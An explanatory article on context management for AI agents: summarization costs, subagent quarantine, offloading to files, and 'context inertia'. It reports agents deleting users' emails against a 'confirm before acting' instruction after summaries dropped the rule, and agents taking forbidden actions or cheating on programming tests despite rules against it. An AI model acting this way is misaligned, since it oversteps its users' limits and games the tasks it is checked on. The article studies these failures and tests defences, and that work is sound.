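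Towards AI also recalculated the cost of its recorded sessions at other prices. It estimated that keeping the full history is cheaper as long as cached input costs less than about $0.55 per million tokens. At $0.50, a common rate for the most capable models, keeping the full history was cheaper for a 22-turn session but more expensive for a 36-turn one.

### Why the two results can differ

The accounting agent could work without what its harness removed, which was only tool calls and their results. The user's request, including the full list of charges, stayed in the context word for word, and the agent could get the current state of the form from the software. The student, by contrast, had stated the important facts only once, in a message that the tutor's harness later summarized.

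The tutor also did worse the more times its history was summarized. It answered every question about planted facts after two or three summaries, but only one in three after five or six. Each summary reduced roughly 150,000 tokens to 1,700, and later summaries could not restore what earlier ones had dropped. Context length doesn't explain these failures, because the tutor failed with contexts of 95,000 to 195,000 tokens and succeeded with full histories of 363,000 to 879,000.

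The researchers also measured different things. Lodha and colleagues checked whether the agent finished a job, while Towards AI checked whether the tutor remembered a particular detail. An agent can finish a job and still forget a detail, a pattern Salle and colleagues found in long programming and research tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the harness summarized at 160,000 tokens or 380,000, and with or without the pruning rule described above. The agents' work was in files, which they could reread after a summary. But GPT-5.3-Codex's score on replicating research papers fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 at the lowest threshold. The study ran each task only twice, so small effects could have gone unnoticed.

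### Lost constraints

The main reliability problem with summarization is that it can drop constraints such as "ask before deleting", which often exist only in the conversation. If a summary omits one, the agent can't recover it from a file and can keep working competently without it.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, posted that she had told her OpenClaw agent to "confirm before acting" and then watched it rapidly delete her emails. Business Insider's headline quoted her as saying she "had to RUN" to her computer. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cited her post and the article and built a controlled version of the incident.

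In one experiment, an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, was told to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until instructed. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness summarized it. A scripted user then sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorize any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before the summary in any of 100 sessions, but deleted emails after it in 30 of them. When the user restated the rule in the first message after the summary, that number fell to 13.

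Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the rule. Losing it made a violation much more likely. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the rule (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the rule survived (8%). The sessions before the summary are an imperfect control, because the agent had not yet received the message to continue. The comparison between 30 and 13 is cleaner, because both groups had the same summaries and mailboxes. It also shows that repeating a rule doesn't fully repair a bad summary. In one session, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails.

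In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted constraints into long conversations and found that on average only 17% survived summarization. With one summarizing prompt, marking a constraint as important raised its survival rate from 24% to 38%. Constraints also survived more often when they came late in the conversation or the conversation was short. Many of these conversations were assembled from separate ones on similar topics, and most of the summarizing models were small or open, so the average may overstate the loss in ordinary use.

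Salle and colleagues examined 44 real coding sessions from Claude Code and found that about 81% of the users' constraints survived the next summary. (With a different model as judge, the figure was about 75%.) The summaries lost only 6% of descriptions of what to build, which the study counts as constraints, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. Unlike a feature, a request not to touch a folder usually leaves no trace in the code.

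Repeated summaries make the loss worse. One of the programming tests had three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one of them and the tenth omitted nearly two, even though the summarizing prompt included an instruction to keep constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7. But the omissions did not explain when agents began to cheat, because the cheating started before the first summary.

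*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the consequences more directly in simulated office and technical work. Agents took forbidden actions in 87% of runs when the constraints were deliberately left out of the summary, and in none when they were kept.

### Keeping constraints out of the summary

The obvious remedy is to store constraints separately so they aren't rewritten, as Breunig's labelled parts would allow. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, copy any constraint into a list and add the list after every summary. More than 90% of the constraints survived in each of three kinds of conversation. When asked to choose between an action that followed a constraint and one that broke it, the agent's model chose correctly 93% to 96% of the time, compared with about 54% after an ordinary summary, which is little better than guessing.

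The method has limits. The small model reads only the user's messages, so it misses rules in documents or tool results. A builder also needs a way to remove rules the user has withdrawn. And choosing the right answer to a two-option question is easier than following a rule through a long task. When a mistake would be serious, it is safer for the harness itself to block the action, for example by withholding the delete tool until the user approves.

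Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, tested a similar method on instruction files from public code repositories. Claude Code's summarizing command, running on Sonnet 4.6, kept 53% of the safety rules after one round and 10% after five. A program that first classified each line and then copied the safety rules word for word kept 96% over five rounds, not counting any rules the classifier missed. Rules phrased as facts, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin", are easy to miss. In a separate test, one model recognized such statements as safety rules only 62% of the time, and a method that checked whether removing the line could make an action unsafe raised this to 90%. The program also kept fewer of the rules, 80%, when the text had to shrink to a tenth of its length.

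### Letting the model decide when to cut

In the setups described so far, the harness decides when to cut. *CTXAgent* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) gives that decision to the model. One tool replaces old history with a summary the model writes, and another replaces individual tool results with one-line notes. The model is also told, in a paragraph of guidance, to summarize when it finishes a substantial piece of work, to avoid frequent rewriting because of the cache, and to preserve the user's facts and standing instructions.

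The results varied greatly among seven recent models. In sessions of 101 to 115 turns, Claude Opus 5.5 summarized three or four times, usually between tasks. Opus and GPT-6.1 Sol cut costs by 16% to 58% compared with keeping everything, with little loss in score. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse Wonder never used the summarizing tool. On the same sessions, Opus cost 34% less in this agent than in the cheapest Claude Code setup the researchers tried, but Sol cost 16% more than in Codex, partly because its summaries were very long. Busch and colleagues ran only three sessions of each main type and caution that results varied strongly.

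Memory was much better than in the tutor tests. The models recalled nearly all the planted facts, and all but Muse Wonder followed the standing rules in more than 99% of replies in these sessions. Claude Code and Codex, which summarize at a fixed threshold, did about as well with their own companies' models, so letting the model decide when to cut does not explain the improvement. The rules were also easy to preserve. One type required the agent to end every reply with a particular reference line, so each recent reply served as a reminder, which would not happen with a rule like a ban on deleting emails.

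## Separate threads and outside storage: quarantine and offloading

An agent can also keep text out of its main context by giving work to another agent, which Breunig calls quarantine, or by putting information in a file, which he calls offloading. In October 2026 he recommended combining the two for agents that get stuck on an idea.

### How quarantine works

Suppose an agent is repairing a program and needs to know how an outside library handles dates. With quarantine, it gives that question to a subagent:

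1. The main agent calls a delegation tool and writes out the task, such as "find out which date formats this library accepts."
2. The harness starts a second agent. Its context contains the task, its own instructions and its tool definitions, but none of the main agent's history.
3. The subagent searches and reads, and the results fill its own context.
4. The harness returns the subagent's final answer to the main agent as a tool result and leaves out everything else.

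Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes subagents that use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. If the main agent read 40,000 tokens of documentation itself and then made 50 more calls, it would resend two million tokens of documentation. If a subagent did the reading and returned a 1,500-token summary, the main agent would resend only 75,000 tokens over the same calls. The subagent's failed attempts also stay out of the main context.

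In Breunig's 2026 demonstration, quarantine is a single function that the main agent can call as a tool to start a subagent. The subagent starts with a blank history but works in the same environment as the main agent, so any files it changes stay changed. A builder can also give each kind of subagent its own tool loadout.

The separation can fail by accident. *The Orchestrator's Tax*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, describes a session in which three subagents worked in parallel and finished in about 12 minutes instead of roughly 25. Partway through, the main agent suggested checking on them. The tool it used copied one subagent's full transcript into the main context, adding tens of thousands of tokens.

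### Anthropic's research system

Breunig's main example of quarantine is Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system* (June 2025). In that system, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 splits up a research question, and subagents running Claude Sonnet 4 investigate the parts in parallel. On Anthropic's internal test of research tasks, this system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The system divided the work among subagents and found the correct answers, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed.

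The task suits quarantine well because finding one company's board doesn't depend on finding another's. But the system is expensive because it uses so many tokens. Anthropic reported that its agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. Its multi-agent systems therefore use nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent, though these are general averages, not figures for the same tasks.

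The extra token use also makes the 90.2% harder to interpret. Anthropic says multi-agent systems succeed mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. A single agent allowed more tokens might therefore have closed part of the gap, so the result doesn't show how much the separate contexts contributed.

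The lead agent also has to judge how many subagents a question needs. Early versions sometimes started 50 for a simple query, according to a passage Willison quoted from Anthropic's post.

### Cognition's objection

Breunig warned in his original post that problems requiring several agents to share context "aren't particularly suited to this tactic." Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had objected more strongly earlier that month. In "Don't Build Multi-Agents", Walden Yan argued that dividing a task among agents usually makes them less reliable. Antonelli (2025) quotes Yan's two principles in *Context Engineering*. The first is to "share full agent traces, not just individual messages", where a trace is the complete record of an agent's steps. The second is that "actions carry implicit decisions", which lead to bad results when they conflict.

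In Yan's example, which the online guide *Cognition / Devin* retells, an agent has to build a copy of the mobile game *Flappy Bird*. It gives one subagent the background and another the bird. The first produces scenery that looks like *Super Mario Bros.*, and the second produces a bird that neither looks nor moves like the one in *Flappy Bird*. The main agent then has to combine two pieces that don't fit. Each task description left many choices open, and neither subagent knew what the other had chosen.

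According to *why cognition does not use multi agent systems* (2025), sharing more context only partly solves this. Subagents would need to see everything the main agent saw and did. Each would then start with a long context, which loses most of the benefit of quarantine. Subagents working in parallel still wouldn't know about each other's new decisions, so they could duplicate code or write parts that don't work together.

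Both companies have since been more specific about when to use several agents. In September 2025, Anthropic recommended subagents for complex research and analysis that benefit from parallel exploration. It suggested notes for iterative development with clear milestones, and summarization for long back-and-forth conversations.

In April 2026 Yan published a follow-up, "Multi-Agents: What's Actually Working". Cognition now accepts "a narrower class" of multi-agent systems, in which several agents contribute ideas but only one writes. Cognition (2026) announced that it had built a few such arrangements into Devin. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) lists three: a separate agent reviews the code, a small model consults a larger one on selected problems, and a managing agent delegates work.

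The two companies now give fairly similar advice. Agents can split up reading and checking with little risk, but decisions that have to fit together are safer in one context. This agrees with Breunig's restriction, but neither company bases its advice on a published comparison across different kinds of task.

### The "think" tool is not offloading

In offloading, an agent saves information outside its context and reads it back when needed. For example, it might save an 8,000-token test report to a file and keep only the file's name in the conversation. Breunig wrote that this might be his favourite tactic because it is "so simple you don't believe it will work."

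His chief example was Anthropic's *The "think" tool* (2025). He mistakenly described the tool as a scratchpad for notes that "don't cloud its context". The tool has one input, a thought, and according to its definition, using it will "just append the thought to the log." Willison (2025) wrote in *The "think" tool*, "This tool does nothing at all." The thought is stored only in the tool call, which stays in the conversation like any other, and the harness resends it with every later call to the model.

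The tool therefore makes the context longer, and Anthropic lists longer prompts and more output among its drawbacks. This doesn't fit Breunig's own definition of offloading. *Common Strategies for Context Management*, another online guide, repeats Breunig's mistake by saying the tool's notes leave the active context uncluttered.

The 54% improvement that Breunig cites comes from one part of Anthropic's test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on tau-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks. In the airline tasks, the success rate on a single attempt rose from 37.0% to 57.0%, a gain of 20 points, or 54% in relative terms, when the model had both the tool and a prompt with examples of how to reason about airline requests. The tool alone produced a smaller gain. Anthropic did not test the prompt alone, so the tool's share of the full gain is unclear. In the easier retail tasks, the tool alone raised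 the success rate from 78.3% to 81.2%.

These results support letting a model reason between tool calls, especially when it must follow detailed policies, but they provide no evidence about storing notes elsewhere. The tool is now largely obsolete. Since 15 December 2025, Anthropic has recommended using extended thinking, the model's built-in reasoning, instead of the tool in most cases. Docker includes a similar tool in its software for running agents but calls it unnecessary for models with built-in reasoning.

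In his October 2026 talk, Breunig described offloading as storing information "in the environment, such as Markdown files or a database." This wording fits the tactic much better, and he didn't mention the "think" tool in the talk.

### Memory tools and note files

Several products now offer this kind of offloading. Anthropic released a memory tool in public beta with Claude Sonnet 4.5 that lets an agent save information in files and consult it later. Anthropic also recommends simpler methods, such as having an agent keep a to-do list or a NOTES.md file. In one of its examples, Claude plays *Pokémon* and keeps maps, combat strategies and running counts over thousands of steps. After a context reset, Claude reads its notes and continues training sequences that last for hours.

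An agent can also keep large material out of its context from the start. To analyse a database, Claude Code can write a query, save the results to a file and look at only the first or last few lines. The context then contains the file's location and those lines instead of the full results.

Some memory files save no space in the context, because their text is loaded into it. Claude Code, for example, loads CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions and background for a project, at the start of a session. This is useful for a constraint such as "ask before deleting", because nobody has to repeat it in the next conversation.

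Files can also reduce what gets lost between agents. A subagent can save its full findings to a file and return only the location, so the main agent can read the original instead of relying on a summary that may leave something out. In Anthropic's research system, the lead agent saves its plan to memory. These methods work only if agents save the right things and can find them again, and every lookup takes time.

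### Context inertia

In a post of 14 October 2026, Breunig introduced "context inertia", his name for an agent's tendency to stick with an idea after the evidence goes against it. He considers it part poisoning and part distraction, made worse because AI companies train their models to be persistent. He thinks people noticed it only recently because agents can now run for days.

One of his examples is Memento, a harness from Anthropic. An agent works for a fixed time, such as an hour and a half, then writes a short note for a new agent that inherits the files and the environment but not the conversation. Anthropic designed Memento to stop agents from fixating. For example, one agent spent hours on package versions although the bug was elsewhere.

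Breunig's other evidence comes from "autoresearch", in which an agent repeatedly proposes a solution, receives a score and tries to improve on it. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had single agents try to reduce the number of clock cycles a program used on a simulated processor. Over three runs, 532 of the agents' 763 turns produced no new solution and used 66% of the money. In all but one of those turns, the agent made no edit and said it had reached a plateau. One agent wrote that it had reached "the practical limit of this machine configuration" at 1,710 cycles. It later reached 1,644, and a team of agents with periodic resets reached 1,077.

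This behaviour fits Breunig's definition only partly, because some agents kept refining the same idea but many had stopped pursuing anything. A long history seems to make agents cautious as well as stubborn. On another task, a programming contest problem, Tan and colleagues found that agents' edits shrank from around 100 lines to a few as their sessions grew, and the amount of reasoning fell to a third or less of its initial level.

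In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent eight times on one contest problem, with no resets, and found that chance early choices can have lasting effects. The final scores ranged from 68.3 to 100.0, and the gaps persisted even after much more computing. To see whether the agents were exploring different ideas, they had a language model judge how similar the solutions were and mapped the results. Each run's solutions tended to stay in one region of the map.

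The agents stayed in these regions even though their harness periodically summarized the conversation. Breunig concludes that summarization "doesn't work" against inertia. He reasons, plausibly, that a summary preserves the work in progress, which may be the idea the agent should abandon. But Cai and colleagues did not compare agents with and without summarization, so their result shows only that summarization was not enough.

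### Clearing the conversation and keeping the files

Breunig recommends clearing the conversation but keeping the agent's results. A new agent starts with a blank history, as in quarantine, and reads them from files, as in offloading.

The method Cai and colleagues tested adds competition between agents:

1. Four agents start with no files, and the harness keeps the one with the highest score.
2. That agent continues alone until the run has used a third of its budget.
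3. The harness makes four copies of its files and gives each to an agent with an empty conversation.
4. Each new agent spends about 6% of the budget. The harness keeps the best and discards the others.
5. The winner continues alone, and the harness repeats the process after two-thirds of the budget.

On 13 research and engineering tasks, the method averaged 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. A single long run with the same budget averaged 0.47, and the best of four shorter runs averaged 0.54. The method had the highest average on every task except a code-breaking one, where the single long run did best.

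Much of this gain came from choosing among several agents. Cai and colleagues tested the two parts separately on 11 of the tasks. A single run scored 0.45. Clearing the conversation alone raised the score to 0.55, branching alone raised it to 0.57, and using both raised it to 0.71. The rise from 0.45 to 0.55 is the most direct evidence for Breunig's advice, because those agents lost only their conversations and still had all their files.

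Tan and colleagues' harness cleared more, deleting the conversation and every earlier solution except the best one. To test this, they took agents that had stalled on a contest problem and either let them continue or restarted them from their best solution. Each agent then made 30 more proposals.

| Setup | Gain when continuing | Gain after forgetting | Cost when continuing | Cost after forgetting |
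|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | 4.5% | $6.66 | $3.44 |
| Four separate agents | 1.9% | 7.0% | $27.51 | $13.97 |
| Four agents sharing solutions | 1.4% | 9.2% | $24.67 | $15.32 |

Forgetting cost less because the agents no longer resent their long histories. Over the first ten proposals, the typical edit was 40 lines after forgetting and 6 when continuing. The gains are less certain than the averages suggest, since this comparison used one task and three repeats per setup. For the agents sharing solutions, the 9.2% gain had a standard deviation of 6.9 points. Three other tasks also favoured teams with forgetting over ordinary parallel agents, although those teams shared solutions as well. (Cmpnd, the company Breunig co-founded, is among the study's funders.)

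In his talk, Breunig described both methods as clearing the context while keeping the artifacts in the environment. Cai and colleagues did this, but Tan and colleagues also removed most of the artifacts, so their experiment can't show whether the old conversation or the old solutions held the agents back.

Breunig tells programmers to try a reset when an agent behaves strangely, and he treats about 200,000 tokens as his own warning point. That number is a rule of thumb, since neither experiment tested a token threshold.

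### What a reset can lose or leave behind

The conditions in these experiments suited resets. Every solution had an automatic score, which the harness could use to select the work to keep. Tan and colleagues also gave each fresh agent the full task instructions again. An agent managing someone's email usually has no such score, and some of its constraints may exist only in the conversation. If its handover note describes the remaining work but omits "ask before deleting", the next agent won't receive that rule. A summary can lose a constraint in the same way, but a very short note has even less room for one.

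A fresh agent may also repeat failed attempts if nobody recorded them, but a full record may lead it back to the same ideas. In one run that Cai and colleagues examined closely, three of the four fresh agents stayed in the same region of the map as before. The fourth moved to a new region, and the run finished with a score of 93.9, compared with a median of 84.6 for single runs. Clearing the conversation gave the agents a chance to explore elsewhere, but the files they inherited could still keep them in the same region.

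Errors saved in files also survive a reset. The Gemini agent's mistaken search for tea had entered its list of goals. If a harness had cleared the conversation but kept that list, the next agent would have started looking for the tea again.

The problem can grow when an agent keeps its memory for months. Breunig ran a personal agent called Hermes for six months and found that the skills it had written for itself had accumulated odd fixes. The agent would solve a task one way, later solve a similar task differently, and keep both methods, so its instructions and memories conflicted. This is one person's experience with one agent, and he gives no count of the conflicts or of any failures they caused, but the mechanism is easy to see. Clearing the conversation would not help, because the conflicts are in the stored files.

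Breunig expects this to be the next major context problem and says nobody has worked out how to handle it. He turns off chatbots' memory feature because it mixes notes from his work with notes from a project with his son. Anthropic is working on a related method called "dreaming", which it describes as a way to organize memory and correct mistakes.
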